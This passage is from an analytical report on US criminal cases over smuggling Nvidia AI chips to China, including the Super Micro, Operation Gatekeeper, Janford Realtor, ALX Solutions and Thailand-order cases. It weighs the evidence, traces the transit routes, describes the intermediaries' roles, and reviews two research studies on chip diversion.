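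The 2023 case against the hard-drive maker Seagate is a stronger rival in size. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle BIS allegations that it had sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives without the required licenses. At $510 million, the Super Micro diversions would be less than half that size. They would be larger only if prosecutors can prove a good part of the greater amount implied by their word "most". The components that Huawei obtained from TSMC might exceed both in computing power if Huizenga's figure of 1.5 million chips is right.

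Moolenaar's "would be" was therefore reasonable for the case as charged, at least by value. The claim becomes an overstatement when people drop the conditional or treat the full $2.5 billion as the size of the violation. Epoch AI's narrower claim, that the case is the largest indictment for chip diversion so far, is easier to support.

### Reports about the buyer and its customers

Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company that has played a key part in Thailand's national AI effort. It also listed Alibaba as one of several final customers. Bloomberg attributed both claims to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

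Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and told Reuters that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Quartz (2026) pointed out that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing.

The identification of Company-1 is better supported than the identification of Alibaba. Prosecutors have described Company-1 in enough detail for a reporter with good sources to match it to a real company, but they have said much less about the customers in China. If Alibaba did receive some of the servers, it may have bought them from a broker without any contact with Super Micro or OBON. Part of its denial would then be true without contradicting the report, but its broader statement about its data centers would still conflict with the report. No published evidence settles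 the matter.

### Super Micro's account

Super Micro says that it did nothing wrong and that the defendants deceived it. The company is not a defendant, the indictment does not name it, and it says it is cooperating with investigators. On March 19 it placed Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, when the company's shares fell 33 percent. In a statement quoted by CRN, Super Micro called the alleged conduct "a contravention of the Company's policies and compliance controls". In a later letter to investors, Liang described the company as a victim.

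The indictment partly supports this, since the dummy servers would have been pointless if the whole compliance team had been in on the scheme. But the auditor in late 2024 was allegedly on the defendants' side. Prosecutors describe a company that had genuine compliance checks and people senior enough to get around them.

Super Micro's independent directors investigated with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. On August 20, 2026, the company announced that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who is no longer a senior manager. The directors also found no evidence that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment but only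 some of the other customers who had bought restricted products, and the company published few details of their findings. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here".

The company said it had disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and had dismissed some of them. This suggests that the problems went beyond two employees and a contractor, though it doesn't necessarily mean that the disciplined employees took part in smuggling.

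In 2024, after EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member reviewed eleven export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already under way. A review of that kind can miss a fraud that relies on convincing paperwork, and the 2026 review may have the same limits.

In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements. Gerut compares this with the China case, in which the equipment also passed through a country where the sale looked legal. The Iran sales were more than twenty years ago and far smaller, and the authorities did not charge Liaw, Liang or Liu in that case. But the earlier case gave the company reason to know how such a route works.

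Investors have gone further than prosecutors. In its suit, the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System accuses the company, Liang, Liaw and the chief financial officer, David Weigand, of misleading shareholders about export compliance. The pension fund cites an earnings call on May 6, 2025, in which Weigand said that China accounted for less than 1 percent of the previous quarter's sales. According to the dates prosecutors give, servers were leaving for China that week. Weigand's figure could still have matched the company's books, which would have recorded a sale to Company-1 as a sale to Southeast Asia. The call therefore doesn't establish whether he was lying or had been misled, but it does show that a company's reported sales by country can be a poor guide to where its chips end up.

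*Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew about illicit* (Morales, 2026) describes a second shareholder suit, which concerns Cenly Chen, Super Micro's former chief growth officer, who is married to a departing Nvidia vice president. The plaintiffs say there was "no way" she did not know about the sales. This is an inference by people seeking damages, and the indictment does not accuse her of anything.

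Official inquiries were still open when the directors finished theirs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed documents about customers, including the one at the center of the indictment. A federal grand jury then subpoenaed material on Liaw and the others. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that prosecutors plan to charge the company. Taiwan has also charged nine people, reportedly including two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

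### Pleas and trial

Liaw pleaded not guilty before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing. Liaw was free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware, and the judge scheduled the trial for November 2.

On October 8, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, one more than the March indictment contained. Three match the original charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The fourth concerns obstruction of justice. Prosecutors had already accused Sun of making false statements to the Commerce Department officer during the December inspection, and that accusation may be the basis for the new count.

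Sun's plea is the strongest evidence of a conspiracy to send Super Micro's servers to China, but like Hsu's in the Gatekeeper case, it binds only him. Press reports of the plea do not say that Sun admitted to any particular quantity, so the $510 million figure and the claim of "most" remain allegations.

Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw's trial is due to start six months earlier. Courts often delay sentencing a defendant who has agreed to testify until he has done so. The schedule would fit such an agreement, but press reports have not disclosed the terms of Sun's deal. If Sun does testify, he could tell the jury what Liaw knew about the boxes in the warehouses, and the defense could respond that he has good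 reason to please the prosecutors.

Liaw's trial moved from November to March 2027 because of the grand jury subpoena. His lawyer told the court about the subpoena at a June 10 hearing and argued that Super Micro's response could turn up documents useful to the defense, according to *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). In August, Gerut confirmed the March date. The most serious charge, conspiring to violate the export control law, carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two carry up to five years each.

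Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case and had still not appeared in court by October 2026. US courts generally cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so a verdict on Liaw would leave the charges against Chang unresolved.

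## Four smaller US cases

The other four cases that fit Moolenaar's description involve far less money than the Super Micro case, but one has probably gone further in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, most likely in the ALX Solutions case. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty, while two other men deny the charges against them. The accounts of the Janford Realtor case and the Thailand orders still rest on allegations.

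Press coverage of all four cases declines after the first announcements. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published by EconoTimes on December 1, 2026, is weak evidence for the outcome of any single case. It reported that five US prosecutions had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but mostly didn't say which case each belonged to. It counted 14 defendants, one fewer than the 15 people in the five cases covered here. It also gave May 3, 2027, as Liaw's court date, so either the Super Micro trial has been postponed again from March or the site made a mistake.

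| Case | Chips | Money from China | Stopped or seized | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars' worth, in at least 21 shipments | Numerous payments, one of $1 million | The defendants' phones | Probably one guilty plea (January 2026) and a sentence of a year and a day (June 2026) |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped | More than $3.89 million | Ten supercomputers and 50 H200s | Indictment (November 2025) |
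| Operation Gatekeeper | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | More than $50 million | More than $50 million in Nvidia goods and cash | Guilty pleas from Hsu and Hao Global; not-guilty pleas from Gong and Yuan, with a trial postponed in June 2026 |
| Thailand orders | 600 servers with controlled chips ordered, 500 more sought | Not stated | Nothing; neither sale went through | Complaints and first court appearances (March 2026) |

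### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28 when charged, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, a Los Angeles suburb. The company had three people, with Geng handling the finances and Yang serving as secretary, according to PC Gamer's *Alleged three-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars*. Prosecutors did not charge the third person alongside them. ALX started shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the chips that ALX allegedly exported. The timing is consistent with a business built to get around the rule, but demand for AI chips was also rising fast.

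The evidence the Justice Department has described is mainly paperwork. Export records showed a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones going to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder arranges transport for other people's goods, so it is an unlikely final customer for AI chips. None of the companies listed as recipients had paid ALX. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. It is hard to find an innocent reason why no recipient ever paid, although third parties sometimes pay for goods in legitimate trade.

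The department did not name the chip or say how many ALX exported, but it quoted a description of the chip as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market". If the "tens of millions of dollars" covers 21 shipments, the average shipment was worth about $1 million to $5 million. At roughly $23,000 per chip, the price Hsu paid in the Gatekeeper case, each shipment would have held about 40 to 200 chips, few enough to pass as ordinary computer freight.

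The department has not said what first led investigators to ALX. Agents searched its office in the days before the arrests of August 2, 2025, and took the defendants' phones. They found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. The department did not mention any seized chips in its announcement, so the goods had probably left the country long before the search.

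At the first hearing, a judge set Geng's bond at $250,000 and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang, with arraignment to follow in September. What happened next is less certain. On January 16, 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles federal court to conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). On June 12, a judge in the same district imposed the sentence of a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

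The summaries of both articles leave out the defendant's name. The court, kind of chip, nationality, place of residence and value all match the ALX case, and both Clough and the Justice Department put the value at "tens of millions of dollars". The charge differs slightly, because the ALX complaint accused Geng and Yang of violating the export control law and the January plea was to conspiracy. Prosecutors often change the charge when they negotiate a plea, so this matters less than the possibility of a second case of this kind in the Los Angeles court, which covers the most populous federal district in the country. The sentence very likely belongs to the ALX case, but this is unconfirmed. If it does, it is still unclear whether Geng or Yang received it, or what happened to the other.

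Federal inmates can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year, so someone sentenced to a year and a day can leave after about ten months. The original charge carried a maximum of 20 years.

### Janford Realtor

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company. Prosecutors say the scheme ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Ho, Li and Jing Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa, allegedly looked for customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and a second American company. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that they bought the chips from several suppliers, including the fourth defendant, Brian Raymond. The chips then went through Malaysia and Thailand.

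Unlike the others, Raymond had a real business selling this equipment. The indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Gerut found that his LinkedIn page named Bitworks, which advertised itself as a certified Nvidia cloud partner. He also listed himself as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia. Corvex told Gerut that it had no part in the alleged conduct and had withdrawn a job offer to Raymond, who had been a consultant. If the charges are right, a real estate company that had no property could get controlled chips because its supplier was part of the plan.

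The Justice Department says the indictment covers four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which would have sent ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The A100 was four years old by then, while the H200 was close to the best chip Nvidia sold. The ring was therefore moving to much more powerful chips when agents intervened, and only the least valuable ones reached China.

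The men allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That is probably less than the goods were worth. At the Gatekeeper price, the 50 H200s would have cost over $1.1 million. The ten supercomputers would have added about $1.8 million for the chips alone, if each held eight H100s. That would leave less than $1 million for the 400 A100s, or under $2,500 each, which is implausibly cheap. The buyers may not have paid in full for the two exports that failed, or some of the money may have come by another route.

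Ho faces the most charges, with four counts of violating the export control law, three of smuggling and nine of money laundering. His four export counts match the number of exports, which suggests that prosecutors think he was involved in all of them. Raymond faces two export counts, one smuggling count and seven money laundering counts, while Li and Chen each face one export count and one smuggling count. All four defendants also face two conspiracy charges, one for conspiring to violate the export law and one for conspiring to launder money.

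The department has not said how it discovered the scheme. US Attorney Gregory Kehoe publicly asked why a Tampa realty company would be sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. If Janford's name was on the export papers, officials could have asked the same question before the first two exports. The government now wants to keep the 50 H200s through forfeiture, a court process that transfers property connected with a crime to the government. The department did not mention forfeiture of the supercomputers. It said only that agents had prevented their export, so a seller may never have delivered them.

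Fortune (2026) still described the accusations as allegations in May 2026, and EconoTimes did the same in December. That suggests there had been no trial, though one of the four could have pleaded guilty without either outlet mentioning it.

### How Hsu bought the Gatekeeper chips

Operation Gatekeeper has the best evidence of the four cases because Hsu's guilty plea confirms some of the allegations. Prosecutors said at a press conference that his was the first conviction in an AI chip smuggling case (Click2Houston, *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*, 2025).

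Hsu used Hao Global, a shell company near Houston, to buy from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. He agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for around $160 million, according to The Wire China, which drew on his plea agreement. The chips came on baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that he got business leads from companies in China and received payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

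The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that an American customer would use them, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the chips from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina in November, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped.

The buyer in the second, larger order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that The Wire China linked to Shengda, a data center logistics firm in Shenzhen. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. The $55.6 million order was for 300 baseboards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu said the user was an AI company in Thailand. In February he tried to export the first 32 baseboards through Atlanta,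 where BIS agents detained them. The shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified", according to court documents that CyberScoop obtained.

Lenovo says that Hsu lied to it, and nothing in the court documents suggests that the company took part in the scheme. It called the transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale". That fits the first order, for which Hsu had claimed an American user, but fits the second poorly, because Lenovo had been told that those chips would be exported to Thailand. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, told The Wire China that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have checked its customer more carefully. Hao Global was a shell company placing orders worth tens of millions of dollars, which seems to warrant a closer look.

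### Relabeling as "SANDKYAN"

After Atlanta, Hsu began sending chips to warehouses around New York City, where workers disguised them. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran a small New York technology company, directed the workers through a Chinese-language group chat with 20 to 30 members. He allegedly told them which warehouse to go to and had them cover Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers reading "SANDKYAN", which the Justice Department calls a fake company. One worker told investigators that the job paid cash, according to CyberScoop.

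The new labels also supported false export declarations. US exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a license. The declarations for these goods called them "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers", according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by BIS agent Tyler Fox in the case against the third man, Benlin Yuan. A customs officer who opened a box marked "adapters" and saw Nvidia's name would have had good reason to be suspicious. An unfamiliar brand would have attracted less attention, although anyone who knew what an Nvidia baseboard looked like could still have recognized it.

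Investigators found five instances of shipments going to the New York-area warehouses for relabeling. Prosecutors say the disguised chips then went to Canada, and The Wire China thought they likely continued from there to China. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) charges Gong with conspiracy and smuggling.

Hsu was only one source of the chips. In two cases, pallets for the New Jersey warehouse came from a Massachusetts vendor whom prosecutors have not charged. Fox dates the wider conspiracy around the Hong Kong company to at least November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first order. He also lists A100s and Super Micro servers among the goods the group sought, although Hsu's plea covers only H100s and H200s. So Hsu appears to have joined an existing operation, and the amounts he admitted to are only part of what it handled.

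### A ransom paid to the government

A tip exposed the scheme on May 10, 2025, when agents learned that pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. The source of the tip is not publicly known. Two days later agents went there, one of them undercover, and saw people putting on the SANDKYAN labels. BIS then detained the chips and moved them to a government-controlled building.

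The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. On May 20 someone connected with Fortune Global contacted the agent and offered $1 million to get them back if a team could inspect them first. The agents agreed. According to The Wire China, six days after Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy, inspectors came to the government's warehouse and compared the SANDKYAN boxes with photographs of the original Nvidia labels. An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled bank account. When three trucks arrived the next day to collect the goods, BIS agents detained them.

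Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, a data center services company in Virginia with a parent company in Beijing. Prosecutors say he helped organize the inspection, and at least four of the six inspectors worked for him. Fox says a contact in Shenzhen told Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention that the goods were going to China, and that Yuan agreed. After BIS sent a formal detention notice, Yuan allegedly helped develop a false account of who the customer was, hoping to get the chips released.

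Yuan also faces an accusation about a separate batch of GPUs, which his company stored and eventually shipped abroad for the Hong Kong company. A contact at the Shenzhen company told one of Yuan's employees to replace the Nvidia labels with fake ones. Yuan objected because he thought fake labels would look suspicious, so the employee removed the Nvidia labels without replacing them.

Much of this last part depends on that employee, who is now a cooperating witness. Fox says the witness has no criminal record and is getting no money or leniency for cooperating, but the witness is applying for permanent residency, which the defense may raise at trial. Yuan's lawyers could also point out that he allegedly joined only on May 21, 2025, after Hsu's first order had reached Hong Kong and agents had detained the chips in Atlanta and New Jersey. Because the charge is conspiracy, prosecutors need to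 show that Yuan knew the plan was to send controlled chips to China without a license. Their most direct evidence of that is the instructions to the inspectors.

### Three different sums of $50 million

Accounts of Gatekeeper include three separate figures of about $50 million. The first is the more than $50 million in wire transfers that Hsu and Hao Global received from China.

The second is the value of what the government seized. The Justice Department's national press release gives it as more than $50 million "in Advanced GPUs" in the headline, but as "over $50 million in Nvidia technologies and cash" in the text. The department's Houston office used the same headline but gave no seizure figure in the text. The version that includes cash is more careful and fits the known seizures better. Agents took more than $30 million from the New Jersey warehouses, according to Covering Katy News'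 *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The 32 baseboards in Atlanta would have been worth about $6 million at the price Hsu had agreed. That leaves around $14 million for cash, including the $1 million ransom, and for any goods seized elsewhere. So $50 million is probably too high a figure for the chips alone.

The third is an estimate, also in Covering Katy News, that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. This figure matters most for judging the size of the trade, and it is the least certain. Hsu's first order accounts for $10.8 million. Fox says that Hao Global bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from the company that The Wire China identifies as Lenovo, and much of that ended up in government warehouses. For $50 million worth to have reached China, Hsu must have bought much more than Fox's minimum, or the estimate must include chips from other suppliers.

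The $160 million in the headlines includes attempted exports and matches the price of all the chips Hsu agreed to buy. CyberScoop exaggerated when it wrote that Hao Global had sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses. If Fox's minimum is close to the real total, roughly $100 million worth of the chips may never have left Lenovo.

### The Houston trial

Hsu pleaded guilty two months before the government announced the case. He faced up to ten years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gain from the crime. The court had set sentencing for February 18, 2026, but The Wire China mentioned only his plea when it wrote about the case later that month, so the hearing may have been postponed.

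If convicted, Yuan could receive up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China complicates their trial more directly than any other chip smuggling case, because it covers one of the two chips involved. The defense could use the decision to question how dangerous the exports were, or whether the rules were as clear as prosecutors say.

Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt at first ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House material on that policy as part of discovery, when each side must share relevant evidence. The order effectively treated the president as part of the prosecution team, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, and it was vague about which records prosecutors had to find. If the order had stood, the government might have had to choose between handing over private presidential discussions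 and dropping the case.

Hoyt withdrew his demand for the White House records on June 15, 2026. In the last paragraph of an order delaying the trial, he accepted that the department had met its obligations without them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). In December, EconoTimes still described the relabeling as an allegation, which suggests that the trial had not ended by then.

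The policy change is a weak legal defense, because the exports in the case took place months earlier, by May 2025. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department has to prosecute violations of the law as it stood at the time. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases there, suggested that prosecutors might call a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy then in force. A jury could still find it strange to convict someone for selling a chip whose sale the president has since agreed to allow.

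### The Thailand orders

The Georgia case is about two large purchases that failed. Prosecutors say that Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China.

In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million, 600 of which contained a chip that required a license for export to China. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order. The Justice Department has not said where that money came from or whether the seller returned it. The price is consistent with servers that each hold eight H100-class chips. If so, the 600 controlled servers would have held about 4,800 chips, two-thirds as many as Hsu agreed to buy.

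The order first ran into trouble when English asked the seller, which was about to carry out a compliance review, to copy Zheng and Kelly on the email thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, that US companies could not sell to businesses with headquarters there, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. In early February the chipmaker ran its own check but could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through.

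English tried again in April 2024. Using the name of a second Thai company, he asked the same seller for 500 more servers with controlled chips and signed another end-user certificate. That deal failed too, though the department has not explained why. The seller had caught him two months earlier, so it is odd that he got as far as signing a new certificate. The seller may have been humoring him, or its staff may not have connected the two orders.

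Both checks worked, but the plotters made their scheme easy to spot. They brought a man with a Chinese company into a compliance discussion about a Thai order, and they had no convincing Thai customer. Hsu gave Lenovo a simpler story for an order one-sixteenth the size and got the chips. A $170 million order from an unknown buyer is also among the most likely to attract the chipmaker's attention, so the case is weak evidence of how well sellers check smaller orders.

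Since no chips moved, prosecutors need to prove what the three men intended, and they have unusually direct messages about it. In a group chat called "GPU Partnership", Kelly told English in June 2023 that the other side wanted more details about his company. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." A month later Zheng wrote about what the chips would sell for in China. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to recruit new partners, which called China a banned country and said the business was worth millions of dollars in profit per order. Zheng answered within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He said this would draw the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence".

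The defense may argue that the defendants only talked about a business that never existed. The certificates and the $20 million payment make that hard to believe, at least in English's case, because he signed the papers and sent the money. The messages are the main evidence tying Kelly and Zheng to the plan.

The arrests came two years after the second order, and the department has not said how it learned of the case. The seller or the chipmaker could have reported the orders, or investigators could have found the messages while investigating something else. Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and the government asked a court in California to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. None of the three had reportedly entered a plea by then. Prosecutors normally have 30 days after an arrest to obtain an indictment, unless the court allows more time, so the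 case has probably moved past the complaint stage.

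## Transit countries and intermediaries

All five US schemes went through a third country, or would have, but no two took the same route. Most of the roles recur, such as posing as the buyer, finding customers and paying. The schemes depended above all on giving the seller a false answer about who would use the chips.

### The routes

The table covers both where the chips went and where a country mattered only on paper or as a source of money.

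| Case | Taiwan | Singapore | Malaysia | Thailand | Hong Kong | Direct from US warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | None alleged | Freight forwarders received chips | Freight forwarders received chips | None alleged | Source of some payments | None alleged |
| Janford Realtor | None alleged | None alleged | Transit | Transit | None alleged | None alleged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | None alleged | Transit for the first order; bank account | Bank account | False user in the second order; bank account | Destination of the first order; base of the logistics firm | Alleged shipments and attempts to China and Hong Kong |
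| Super Micro | Super Micro's own facilities | None alleged | None alleged | Home of Company-1, according to press reports | None alleged | None alleged |
| Thailand orders | None alleged | None alleged | None alleged | Declared destination; nothing shipped | Home of one defendant | None alleged |

Thailand appears in four cases, more than any other country, but the Janford case is the only one in which prosecutors say chips passed through it. In Gatekeeper, Thailand was named on orders that never shipped and was the site of a bank account. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say only that Company-1 was in Southeast Asia.

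Hong Kong differs from the other places in the table because the US requires a license to send these chips there, just as it does for mainland China, according to the Justice Department. A smuggler therefore gains nothing by declaring Hong Kong as the destination, and Hsu's first order was already illegal when it arrived there.

The same rules cover re-exports, meaning shipments of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. Moving a server from Bangkok to Shenzhen without a license breaks US law even if Thai law allows it. But US agents cannot search a warehouse in Bangkok on their own authority, so they need the local government's help or the company's consent.

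### The roles

A front company poses as the real buyer or user, while a straw purchaser buys for someone it hides from the seller. The same company often did both. Brokers connect customers in China with people who can get the chips, and a paymaster supplies the money.

| Role | ALX Solutions | Janford Realtor | Operation Gatekeeper | Super Micro | Thailand orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | Possibly ALX itself | Janford | Hao Global | Company-1 | Two Thai companies |
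| Distributor or manufacturer | Not named | Raymond's company, allegedly part of the plan | Lenovo, which says Hsu deceived it | Super Micro, with alleged accomplices inside | A California seller; no sale completed |
| Broker | Not identified | Ho, Li and Chen | Hsu, using leads from China | Sun and others | Zheng and Kelly |
| Straw purchaser | Not identified | Janford and a second US company | Hao Global and others | Company-1 | English |
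| Freight forwarder | Companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Not named | Fortune Global | An unnamed logistics firm | None needed |
| Paymaster | Companies in Hong Kong and China | Unnamed senders in China | Fortune Global and others | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In all five cases, prosecutors allege that someone put a false name on the paperwork to hide the Chinese customer. Brokers and logistics firms also appear repeatedly, although a freight forwarder can move a shipment without knowing its contents or final destination. Prosecutors have not charged any of the freight companies.

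Prosecutors have traced money to China or Hong Kong in three cases and have not publicly said who paid in the other two. None of the 15 defendants is accused of being the final customer. The final customers are therefore the least visible people in every case, and most are probably beyond the reach of US courts.

Some roles appear in only one case. Only Gatekeeper had a crew putting on new labels and a team of inspectors working for the buyer. Only the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged warehouses full of replicas, to account for the thousands of servers their customer was supposed to have. Accomplices on the seller's side are more common. Prosecutors also allege one in the Janford case, and Taiwanese prosecutors have accused employees of both Super Micro and Nvidia.

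### Why the declared buyer mattered so much

Until the license rule of November 2026, a seller generally did not need US government permission to fill an order from a company based in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The seller had to satisfy itself that the customer was real and would keep the chips, and it relied heavily on what the customer said.

The Thailand orders show how easily a smuggler could fake the evidence a seller wanted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* quotes messages in which Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. Kelly compared English's business with CDW, a large American technology reseller that had a good website and published quarterly earnings. English replied that he had already faked the material. Kelly later looked for companies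 willing to act as a "pass through partner" for customers in China.

A smuggler could instead claim that the customer was in the United States, as Hsu did for his first order. As far as the seller knew, the sale then involved no export. But the chips still had to leave the country and somebody had to tell US customs what they were, which explains the false labels and declarations alleged in Gatekeeper.

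Going through a third country took longer but required less disguise at the US border. The exporter could describe the servers accurately and name a destination where they were allowed to go, and the most incriminating part of the trip happened abroad. That may be why the largest alleged scheme used this route. It also helps explain why US agents caught so much of Gatekeeper's stock in American warehouses, while prosecutors say the real servers were gone by the time anyone audited Company-1.

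### Two studies of the pipeline

Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divided chip smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting the goods out of the port, and transshipment. Harithas's paper, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, lists 11 tactics that smugglers could use across these stages.

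Gatekeeper fits every stage of the scheme. Hsu lied about the user, others allegedly falsified the export declarations, a courier flew the first order out through New York, and the chips were transferred between planes in Singapore. The other cases mostly involve the first and last stages. In the Super Micro case, the alleged deception was about who was buying the servers and where they went after Taiwan, and there is little sign that anyone had to deceive US customs. The Thailand orders did not get past the first stage.

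Harithas concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate how many tactics there are and how the risks add up when smugglers combine them. This is a reasonable argument that smugglers have many opportunities, but a smuggler with one reliable method doesn't need the other ten, and a list of possible tactics doesn't show how often anyone uses them.

He wants the government to certify chip distributors and to require preapproved logistics companies, which would report late shipments to BIS. BIS could then send inspectors to check late shipments that look suspicious. He also recommends digital shipping documents, better data analysis and regional teams of BIS staff and foreign customs officers.

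Tracking shipments might have exposed ALX, whose chips went to freight forwarders rather than to likely users. It would have helped less in the Super Micro case, where Company-1 allegedly received the servers and would have confirmed their arrival. Certification has a similar weakness, since Raymond's company was already licensed to sell Nvidia chips and Super Micro was one of the industry's most prominent companies. Harithas's regional teams might have helped more in both cases, because catching the diversion required someone in Southeast Asia to notice the servers leaving again.

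For its report "Covert Compute" (2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

Vietnam and India do not appear in any of the five prosecutions, so the court cases do not cover every route. The sums are small, however, averaging about $270,000 per shipment, a little more than the value of one server in the Thailand orders. All 50 shipments together were worth only slightly more than Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo.

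The study also traced chips to their users, which the US prosecutions mostly have not done. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, roughly a third more than Hsu agreed to pay, though the models may have differed.

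The report also examines who owns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities accuse of diverting chips. Its $4.6 billion in reported Nvidia imports far exceeds everything else C4ADS counted, but an import into Southeast Asia is not by itself a diversion.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the amount of diversion, because it covered only about six months of Chinese government records and counted only chips that the documents named. This method misses smugglers who declare Nvidia boards as "adapters", so the 50 shipments probably come from the more careless or confident smugglers. Chips may also have gone through countries that are not on the list.

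### Singapore's fraud cases

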